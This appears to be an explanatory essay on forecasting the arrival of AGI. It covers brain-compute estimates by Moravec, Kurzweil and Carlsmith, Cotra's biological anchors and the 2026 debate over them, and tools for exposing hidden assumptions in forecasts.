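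The assumption matters most to forecasters who base their forecasts on when computers will match the brain's computing power, because they need a figure for what each cell contributes. When the seven-layer result appeared, St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, concluded, reasonably at the time, that people who hadn't allowed for it were probably underestimating animal brains relative to artificial networks. Two years later, a model with less than a thousandth as many parameters could reproduce the same simulated cell, so anyone who had multiplied their estimate of the brain's computing power by a thousand in 2021 would have had to reverse most of the increase.

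## Dates derived from the brain's computing power

A forecaster can derive an arrival date for AGI by estimating how much computing the brain does, then extending a hardware trend until machines match that amount. This method also assumes that once there is enough computing power, somebody will soon know how to turn it into intelligence.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec started making such forecasts in the 1970s, after finding his laboratory's mainframe far too slow even for simple computer vision. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field was waiting for a few theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec, by contrast, thought theory would follow once researchers had a big enough machine to develop it on.

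Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power, from 1974, compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits and came to about 10¹² operations per second. He later replaced it with an estimate based on the retina, which he works through in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998).

1. The retina reports on about a million patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. Each report says whether there is an edge or a movement.
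2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴.

In his 1988 book he had scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and that change alone raised the estimate tenfold. A version that the Foresight Institute quotes scales by weight, with a factor of 75,000, and also rounds to 10¹⁴.

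The retina was a sensible place to start because researchers understand what it does well enough to write a program that does the same, which they can't do for most of the brain. The third step assumes that tissue used for planning or language needs about as much computing, for its size, as tissue that detects edges.

Moravec offered Deep Blue as a check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The chess machine ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about a thirtieth of that estimate, and played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But a hundredth or a third would have sounded plausible too, so the check could hardly have failed.

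Moravec's figure allows each neuron only about 1,000 instructions per second, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating how much computing an efficient program would need to do the work of a group of a thousand neurons. Simulating the neurons themselves takes far more. An online discussion with the same title as Moravec's paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 magazine article by John Stevens, who thought a Cray supercomputer would need at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second in one retinal cell. If "several" means three, the Cray would run 18,000 times slower than the cell.

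### When the hardware arrived

Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. According to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach this figure in 2023.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine and date | When hardware got there | What AI could do then |
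|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Supercomputer, about 2010 | Early 2000s | Moravec's own vehicles had, by his scale, the brainpower of a guppy |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Supercomputer, about 2008 | 2005 | Robot cars finished a desert race |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer, 2020s | About $10,000 in 2020 | GPT-3 wrote fluent text |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer, 2023 | Supercomputers by 2013, but no $1,000 machine yet | Networks recognised objects in photographs (2013) |

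Moravec's hardware forecasts were good. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and cut the price of the target machine from $10,000 to $1,000. The date still stayed in or near the 2020s because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected. In 2020 a graphics chip with about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second cost roughly $10,000. If prices halve every two and a half years, as one later forecaster assumed, the same computing power would cost $1,000 in about 2028.

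Kurzweil's hardware date was much too early. To meet it, chips would have had to deliver about 2,000 times as much computing per dollar as the 2020 chip within three years. If the price of computing keeps halving at the same rate, that improvement will take until about 2047. AI programs can use low-precision arithmetic, which reduces the shortfall but doesn't eliminate it.

Supercomputers passed both of Moravec's estimates years before any AI could do most human work. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he forecast AGI for 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. His reply was that nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for less. On that view, the fair test is the cheap computer of the 2020s, and AI did improve enormously in those years. But the companies behind that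 improvement trained their models on thousands of chips at once, which his calculation hadn't included.

Moravec also had evidence that hardware was holding the field back. Programs that ran at a million instructions per second could follow a white line, and at a hundred million they could follow a road. Text and speech recognition had improved similarly as computers got faster. The later history of neural networks also supports him. McCarthy's breakthroughs mattered, but Epoch AI notes that many successful methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough computing power.

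### Simulating a brain

Another way to avoid having to understand intelligence is to copy the brain cell by cell. In November 2009 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. It had about 1.6 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses, and each neuron was modeled as a single point, without its branching structure. The simulation ran hundreds of times slower than real time on one of the world's largest supercomputers.

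Henry Markram, who ran the rival Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to call the claim a hoax. He objected that the simulated cells had no branches or detailed ion channels, so the simulation left out nearly everything that makes a neuron what it is. He said it wasn't close to the complexity of even an ant's brain.

Markram was right that nobody had simulated a cat. IBM's network couldn't see, hunt or do anything else a cat does, but its simple neurons may not have been the main reason. The fruit fly model described earlier also used point neurons, and it still predicted how a taste leads to a movement because its makers had a map of the fly's real connections. IBM had no such map for a cat, so it generated the individual connections from general statistics about the cortex.

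Markram's own forecast fared no better. In a talk in July 2009, he said it was possible to build a human brain in ten years. His group's most detailed result, published in 2015, was a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of rat cortex. Even if the number of cells were the only difficulty, simulating a human brain would require nearly three million times as many.

By then the European Union had made his idea the centre of the Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 and cost about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 that its aims were too narrow, and Markram lost control of it the following year. The project ended in 2023 without a working simulation of a human brain, though it had produced a detailed atlas of the brain, a shared research platform and many studies of particular regions and diseases.

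Markram thought the IBM team had assumed away the complexity of the neuron. He included that complexity in his own work, but he still needed data on how the cells connect and how those connections change with learning, which faster computers couldn't supply.

### Carlsmith's four methods

The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, commissioned a more careful estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020).

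The mechanistic method adds up the computation that the brain's parts do. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each of which receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, and a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to represent the effect of each spike. Multiplying these ranges gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Moravec's functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the machine's computing power to match the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure what the visual cortex, the other candidate, does. Some recent network models of retinal cells imply higher figures, but he treats them as weak evidence.

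The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain, which runs on about 20 watts, can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, that is also the most FLOP per second the brain could be doing. The communication method compares how much information moves inside brains and computers, and Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

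Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. The mechanistic range covers a factor of 10,000 and includes Kurzweil's figure and both of Moravec's retina-based estimates, but not Moravec's 1974 estimate. Carlsmith isn't a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

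He qualified the estimate with "given the right software". In 2020, ten of those $10,000 chips had a combined speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If hardware had been the only thing missing, any laboratory with $100,000 could have had human-level AI that year, though memory would have been one obstacle. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a very large brain model, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths, so his program had to regenerate the model's anatomy at every time step.

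The bigger obstacle was the software, which in modern AI comes from training. Training uses far more computing than running the finished system. Carlsmith's example is an image recognition network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated the computing needed to run a mind, but the first one would also have to be trained.

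### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, tried to estimate the cost of training in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned when she released her model that many of its inputs weren't well established. Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes the question as how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when someone could be expected to pay for it.

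Nobody knows how much computing such training would take, so Cotra estimated it from several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors. The figures below, from Epoch AI's summary, are for training with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes training will take | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain does from birth to age 32, with adjustments | 10²⁸ | 5% |
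| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
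| Evolution | All the computing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor was too low.

The "horizon" is the amount of experience a system needs before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. For a network anchor, the cost of training is

FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples.

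Someone learning to catch a ball finds out in about a second whether a new technique works, while someone learning to run a company may wait years. Cotra considered this delay, called the horizon, her largest uncertainty. She gave it a range of one second to a billion seconds, so it could change the computation needed for training by a factor of a billion.

The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement went into the others. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second over 32 years (about a billion seconds) comes to only 10²⁴ FLOP, not much more than the 10²³ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra's central estimate for this anchor is 10,000 times higher. She set it that high partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and partly because a low estimate would have implied a good chance that the computing used for AlphaStar, a program that played the video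 game StarCraft II, was enough to produce transformative AI.

The evolution anchor looks the strangest, because it treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm and assumes 10²¹ of them were alive at any time. But the evolution and lifetime anchors are at opposite ends of the range and nearly cancel out. The weighted average of the exponents in the table gives about 10³⁴·⁸ FLOP. Without those two anchors it gives 10³⁴·⁵, almost exactly the medium-horizon estimate. Either way, training would take about a trillion times as much computing as GPT-3.

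Cotra then estimated how fast developers would close that gap. After 2025, she expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. She expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Together, these trends would multiply effective compute by 2.4 to 2.6 each year. At that rate, it would take 28 to 32 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude.

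The full model, which uses probability distributions and limits on growth, gave a 10% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalls also putting the chance by 2036 at about 15%, and says these figures were close to her overall view at the time. In that update she moved her median to about 2040.

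### Does the brain tell us when?

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now MIRI, argued that no calculation of this kind can produce a date. He wrote his objection as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. In it, he argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing is available, what researchers know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first of these, and in his view, not knowing either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

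He compared computing power with electricity. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He thought computing power seemed a better basis for comparison only because we know less about how brains use it.

The analogy overstates the case, because extra training usually makes an AI system more capable and a better supply of electricity doesn't. By 2020 researchers had measured that relationship between training and capability over many orders of magnitude, which gave Cotra a basis for extrapolating from computing power, and there is no such basis for electricity. But they had measured how well models predicted text and did on tests, so she still had to guess how much computing power an AI system would need to transform the world.

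Yudkowsky's objection to the algorithm estimate was more specific. If algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, then techniques from 2006 should have matched any AI achievement of 2021 with about 50 times as much computing. He thought this was plainly false, because the 2006 techniques couldn't have produced those systems with anything close to that much computing. Some new methods make new tasks possible, and an estimate that assumes steady improvement doesn't account for them. He also thought an estimate based on the method that needs the most computing today would usually be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less and don't forget them.

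He also pointed out that Cotra's median was 30 years away, matching the old joke that AI forecasts always put the event 30 years away. He admitted that as a teenager in 1999 he had made his own forecast, giving 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that could take over its own improvement.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim the report didn't make, that developers would take the expensive route. Cotra had argued that once they could afford it, somebody would take either that route or a cheaper one, so the date was a soft upper bound. She also wrote that the model probably gave too high a chance for the next few years, when other things could hold developers up, and too low a chance for the distant future. Karnofsky thought Moravec's dates looked impressive compared with the common view at the time that AI was nowhere close,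 and he didn't think past forecasts fitted the 30-year joke very well.

An upper bound is easier to defend than a central estimate because it doesn't require knowing which method will produce AGI first. But it holds only if the compute-intensive method works. Yudkowsky also doubted that, and suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Cotra thought the result was most reasonably read as a rough central estimate rather than purely an upper bound, since the considerations that made it too late might balance those that made it too early.

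### What changed by 2026

Five years later, the main complaint about the forecast was that its dates were too late. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks Cotra was right about most of what her critics disputed. Progress did come largely from greater computing power, and measured progress stayed fairly smooth. But he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible, and most people who expected current methods to work had moved their forecasts to between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

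He drew on work by John Crox, who in 2025 checked the assumptions behind a successor to Cotra's model against data from Epoch AI. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 3.6 a year. Algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed an improvement of roughly 30%. Effective compute, which combines the two, had therefore grown by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

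Alexander says that the forecasters expected growth of 3.6 times a year. That is hard to reconcile with Cotra's inputs for the years after 2025, which multiply to about 2.5, the same figure Crox gives for the successor model. It also equals the measured growth in computing before any gain from algorithms. Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025, which might explain some of the difference. If 2.5 is the better figure, her forecast of growth was further off than the usual account suggests.

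Cotra had based her algorithm estimate mainly on one study of six image recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computing needed to match the 2012 model had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this to two or three years because image recognition was a narrow task with a clear score, while a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. Allowing for these extra sub-problems made her forecast later. If she had kept the 16 months and changed nothing else, her long-run inputs would have given about 2044. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like that image test.

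Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on this input than on the others. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that much of the model depended on a few rough guesses, including this one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a fixed number instead of a range, which made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers normal.

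Crox's recalculation gives an average date of about 2030 because he both raised the growth rates and cut the computing required, though Alexander presents the date as the result of correcting the growth rates. Faster growth alone moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the computing required from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² because he judged that the systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He admitted that this share was hard to establish.

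The lower requirement also assumes that additional effective compute will let AI do the remaining 97.5% of tasks, at a rate the model specifies. That may be true, but the biological anchors relied on the same kind of assumption. Crox's most aggressive case had AI doing every task by the end of 2026, a forecast that now looks certain to fail.

In February 2026, a critic on the discussion site LessWrong replied to Alexander's partial defence of Cotra. The critic granted that rough guesses can work when each is off by a factor of about two. With five such guesses, independent errors partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. But averaging doesn't help if the method for producing the guesses isn't relevant to the problem. The critic took the nematode anchor as a sign that it wasn't, in which case an equally irrelevant anchor at the other end offers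 little reassurance, even if the two cancel.

The critic also argued that a new paradigm had appeared. Since 2024, developers have improved their models by letting them reason for longer before they answer, so a model can get better without a much larger training run. GPT-5 was probably trained with less than ten times the computing power of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change interesting but too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky had in mind. One reader of the rejoinder agreed with him, arguing that long reasoning soon becomes expensive and adds little compared with the many orders of magnitude that came from training.

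Cotra's date, unlike I. J. Good's, hasn't passed yet, so people who say her forecast failed are comparing it with newer forecasts. If effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year for six years, it would cover about six of the twelve orders of magnitude, which is about halfway by her measure. If growth then fell back to a factor of 2.5 a year, perhaps because companies could no longer afford to keep raising their spending, the second half would take until about 2041. A date in the 2050s would require a further slowdown, a higher requirement, or an obstacle that more computing power can't remove. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert still expects a date around then, though for a more demanding kind of AI.

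### How much the neuron matters

The number of years that growth takes is the number of orders of magnitude divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. At 3.6 times a year, growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 12 ÷ 0.556, or 21.6 years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover twelve orders | Date, starting from 2020 | Delay from three more orders | Delay from six more orders |
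|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 30.2 | 2050 | 7.5 years | 15.1 years |
| 3.6 times | 21.6 | 2042 | 5.4 years | 10.8 years |
| 10.7 times | 11.7 | 2032 | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |

If neurons are a thousand times as complex as the forecaster assumed, which is roughly what some people concluded from the seven-layer network in 2021, training might take a thousand times more computation. That would delay the forecast date by 5.4 years at the growth rate Alexander says the forecasters expected, or by 2.9 years at the measured rate. These delays are small for a thousandfold error, which explains how Moravec and Kurzweil could disagree by a factor of 200 about the brain's computing power and still name similar dates.

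The error can cause a longer delay in Cotra's network anchors. If neurons are more complex, the model has to do more computation per second, and in her method it also has more parameters and needs more training examples. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the parameters, underestimating a neuron's computation by a factor of a thousand means that training takes a million times more computation than forecast, which doubles the delay. At the measured rate, the delay is still less than six years.

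The growth rate affects the date more than the computing requirement does. Raising it from 2.5 to 10.7 times a year brings the date forward by more than 18 years, so one weak estimate of algorithmic progress distorted the forecast more than all the uncertainty about neurons. Errors in the requirement also shift the date less when growth is fast, so a forecaster who expects fast growth needs to know little about the brain.

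Deriving a date for AGI from the brain's computing power only works if computing power is enough to produce AGI. One commenter on Cotra's report argued that her framework doesn't assume this, because someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can enter a much higher computing requirement. But they would have to know how much higher, and no finite number is right if an ability is missing that no affordable amount of training will produce.

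If there is a 30% chance of that, and nobody finds another way to supply the missing ability this century, the chance of transformative AI by 2052 falls from 50% to 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. The median moves to the year when the original model reaches 71%, since 0.7 × 71% is about 50%. That year is probably decades after 2052, because the model reaches only 78% by 2100. By comparison, a thousandfold mistake about the neuron would have moved the date by 15 years at most.

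## Methods for exposing hidden assumptions

A forecast can depend more on whether computing power is enough for AGI than on any of its numbers, but a reader won't find that assumption by checking the arithmetic more carefully. In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues assembled a set of tools for finding such assumptions in other people's forecasts. A reader can apply the tools in order, starting with what kind of prediction the forecast makes and ending with how far to trust the person who made it.

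### Turning a prediction into a claim that can fail

Armstrong and colleagues sort predictions into four types. A timeline gives a date for an event, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. A scenario describes what would follow from an event, such as mass unemployment if human-level AI is cheap and easy to copy. A plan is a prediction that a course of action will succeed, such as building AI by scanning a human brain and simulating it. The fourth type covers claims about obstacles or the whole field, such as the claim that AI needs a new theory of knowledge.

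A forecast's type affects which other cases are comparable to it. The Dartmouth proposal was a plan with a staff and a schedule, so a reader of *AI prediction case study 1* suggested judging it against other ambitious research projects, such as the Manhattan Project and Japan's failed Fifth Generation computer programme. Judging it against famous remarks about thinking machines would be taking a different outside view, and may give a different answer.

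Forecasters may also reach their conclusions by modelling causes, extending a trend without explaining it, using the outside view, arguing from philosophy, or relying on judgement, with or without relevant expertise. Most combine several of these methods, which can hide the weakest one. In a forecast based on computing power, for example, the trend gives only the year when computers reach a certain speed, and the claim that this speed will produce AI is the forecaster's own judgement.

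Some arguments need rewording before anyone can test them. In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can equal a mind. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic contains a true statement it can't prove, and Lucas claimed that people can see that such a statement is true. He didn't specify a limit on what machines could do, so it is hard to say what observation would prove him wrong. Armstrong and colleagues replaced his conclusion with a weaker, testable claim, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI.

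They also looked for assumptions Lucas had left unstated. His argument works only if a real program resembles an ideal reasoner that has already proved everything its axioms imply, and neither real programs nor people can do that. Supporters of Lucas may have an answer, but the two sides now have a specific assumption to debate.

Armstrong and Sotala warn that this exercise is easy to abuse. A critic can word the missing premises so that they sound foolish, or keep adding minor ones until the forecast becomes a hundred pages of special cases. They would stop adding premises once both sides agree that the list captures their real disagreement.

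### Rerunning history

People who extend a trend usually state few premises, so there is little to examine. Armstrong (2012), in *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, proposed testing these forecasts by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. A plausible history in which only the trend or only the outcome changes suggests that the model is wrong or that it depends on something its maker didn't mention.

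Armstrong's toy example is a claim that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Luther's theses of 1517, whatever happened elsewhere. If a huge asteroid had then landed in the English Channel, the starting point would have been the same but the prediction would have failed. A defender of the claim will reply that "barring asteroids" was obvious and that Luther mattered only in a society with printing presses, and so will state the hidden premises that Armstrong wanted to bring out.

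He then tried the check on a model by the economist Robin Hanson, who treated the growth of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of accelerations. Hanson used the gaps between them and the growth rates that followed to predict another acceleration about three centuries after the industrial one. The economy would then double every week or two, which he thought would require AI or software copies of human brains.

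Armstrong found that the inputs to Hanson's model could easily have been different. A different climate could have kept people hunting for much longer, and farming could have started earlier if more species had been tameable. The outcome could also have changed while Hanson's growth figures stayed the same. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easy to preserve and slice, and brain copies might have been possible by the 1970s. Hanson's date therefore depends on facts about biology that aren't in the model.

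Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns puts the evolution of life, the history of technology and the growth of computing on a single accelerating path. A few more meteor impacts or a worse Black Death would have shifted the earlier parts of that path by centuries or millions of years. Armstrong and colleagues looked for an evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law and found none. They were far more confident in the narrower claim that computing keeps improving exponentially.

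Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, passed the check. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early or that nobody had discovered how to print circuits with light, and found no clear reason to think either would have stopped the trend. LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency* explains that many factors contribute to the doubling, so changing one has a limited effect. The check did reveal one possible hidden assumption, a market economy, since computers in the Soviet bloc fell far behind.

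Readers of Armstrong's post raised three good objections. One calculated that moving the industrial revolution to ancient Greece would shorten the gap between farming and industry from about 12,000 years to 10,000. That might shift Hanson's prediction by a decade, well within its margin of error. Another asked who decides whether an imagined history is plausible. For example, Greek engineers knew about steam, but a useful steam engine needs cheap coal and iron that can hold pressure. A third pointed out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, so its timing may have been less accidental than Armstrong supposed.

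Some also complained that he had treated Moore's law too gently, and that chip makers use it as a planning target, which helps make it come true. A more basic limitation is that the check only examines the past, and a trend that would have survived any change to its past can still run into a physical limit. Passing the check also does not show whether faster chips lead to AI.

### Effort, insight and the limits of expertise

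Armstrong and colleagues prefer evidence to any of this and recommend linking a distant forecast to something people can observe soon. Plans to copy a brain suit this approach because researchers can measure progress in scanning and simulation. A forecaster's earlier predictions, such as Kurzweil's for 2009, are also useful evidence.

They then ask whether the remaining work needs effort or insight. Effort, which they call "grind", means that enough money and labour will get the job done, and the time it takes is fairly predictable. Outside managers estimate the length of projects quite well, and even the announced release dates of video games, which need a lot of creative work, are rarely absurd. Insight means that somebody must have a new idea. Their example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. If building AI is like proving it, forecasters should give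 much wider date ranges.

The distinction between needing more computing and needing new ideas may be getting less clear. If the proofs that AI companies announced in 2026 hold up, machines can already find some new ideas, and buying more computing is one way to get them.

A forecast based on effort isn't automatically better, since the forecaster still has to show that no new idea is needed.

After these steps, some of the forecast will still rest on the expert's word. The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on when experts are worth trusting. Livestock judges and chess masters do well, for example, while stockbrokers and parole officers do badly. He concluded that the task explains much of the difference.

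| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| What they judge stays the same | What they judge keeps changing |
| They judge things | They judge behaviour |
| They agree on what they are looking at | They disagree on what they are looking at |
| The problem is fairly predictable | The problem is hard to predict |
| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
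| The task repeats | The task is unique |
| They get feedback | They get no feedback |
| Objective analysis is possible | Only subjective analysis is possible |
| They can split the problem into parts | They can't split the problem |
| Decision aids are common | Decision aids are rare |

Predicting the date of AGI has most of the features of tasks on which experts perform poorly. Armstrong and Sotala found only one clear exception, which is that everyone expects errors. The lack of feedback is especially damaging, because a researcher can make these forecasts for a whole career without finding out whether they were any good. Forecasters can improve their chances by splitting up the problem, practising on related questions that resolve quickly, or building an explicit model.

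Non-experts deserve no benefit of the doubt, so a reader should judge their arguments without knowing who made them. When that's impossible, Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that the author was the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If this makes the argument seem more or less convincing, the reader was relying on who wrote it.

### Misleading names and first steps

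McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, described how AI researchers can fool themselves. A programmer who names the main part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed, without showing it, that the program understands. McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics" and advised renaming the part G0034 to see whether anyone still believed that it understood anything.

*Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, as Paine (2009) recounts, also mocks researchers who built a first version, found its faults, and then wrote as if a second version without those faults already existed. This is a very common way to assume a difficulty away, because an author who has honestly listed a problem appears to have dealt with it.

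The philosopher John Searle made a similar complaint in 1980. Armstrong and colleagues use SHRDLU, a program from the early 1970s, as an example. It could obey an instruction to pick up a big red block, but its words for "big" and "red" meant nothing outside its small world of blocks.

Another check is to look for the first-step fallacy, the belief that any improvement in a program is progress along a single path that ends in AGI. Hubert Dreyfus took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and revisited the idea in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

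Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, included this among four fallacies that she blamed for overconfident forecasts.

- Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence. This is the first-step fallacy, and her examples include the press calling the chess computer Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution.
- Easy things are easy and hard things are hard. People judge difficulty by their own effort, which is the mistake behind Moravec's paradox.
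- Wishful names describe what programs really do. Mitchell extended McDermott's point to tests. A program can beat people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark by exploiting patterns in the questions, without being able to read in any broader sense.
- Intelligence is all in the brain. She thought that forecasts based on the brain's computing power ignore how far thought depends on the body, emotions and social life.

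She doesn't offer these as a complete list. A workshop report from the same year, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), records her giving five.

Some of these fallacies are more useful than others for checking a forecast. A reader can apply the renaming trick to almost any sentence and see immediately whether the argument still holds. The continuum fallacy is harder to use because some first steps do lead to the goal. The perceptron was a step towards the networks that later learned to recognise objects, but knowing about the fallacy wouldn't have been enough for a critic in 1965 to distinguish the perceptron from the monkey in the tree.

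### The complexity brake and the level of detail

Allen and Greaves (2011) gave a more general reason to expect delay. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that Kurzweil's timetable, with its turning point in 2045, would require scientific understanding of the brain to accelerate massively. They expected it to slow instead. As *The Complexity Brake* quotes them, scientists who study a natural system in more depth usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, an effect they called the complexity brake.

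AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out Allen's argument in steps, which makes it easier to check. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and getting the software requires understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. The conclusion that human-level AI is unlikely by 2045 follows only if all three are unlikely by then, but the complexity brake applies mainly to the first.

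Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, also in 2011. He disputed the claim that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. He argued that the brain's design must be highly repetitive, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and perhaps half of that concerns the brain. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a kind of planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster computers sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000.

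Neither answer is conclusive. A short program can produce behaviour that is very hard to understand, and the genome works only inside a living cell that already has the machinery to read it. The planning problem also has exact answers, so progress on it is weak evidence about tasks that don't. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) objects more simply that scanning lets people copy systems they don't understand.

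In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered how much of the brain's detail would have to be copied. They asked whether the brain, like a computer, has a level below which the details stop mattering. They estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail, and the year when a million dollars would buy it.

| What the simulation represents | FLOP per second | Year for a $1 million computer |
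|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Individual neurons that fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical activity along each neuron's branches | 10²² | 2033 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part of a cell | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

In an informal poll, most of the experts at their workshop expected the right level to be between individual neurons and chemical concentrations. Those levels are 25 years apart in the table, so the choice is a critical assumption. The hardware dates were also too early. At the prices mentioned earlier, a million dollars in 2020 bought about a hundred chips with a combined 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, a hundredth of the requirement in the second row.

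Their question is still useful, even though the dates were wrong. A forecaster who says "a neuron is basically a switch" has chosen a row in this table. If the forecaster names the row, readers can ask what evidence would show that the simulation leaves out too much.

### A worked example: AGI by 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that became one of the best-known arguments for a short AGI timeline. He wrote that it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

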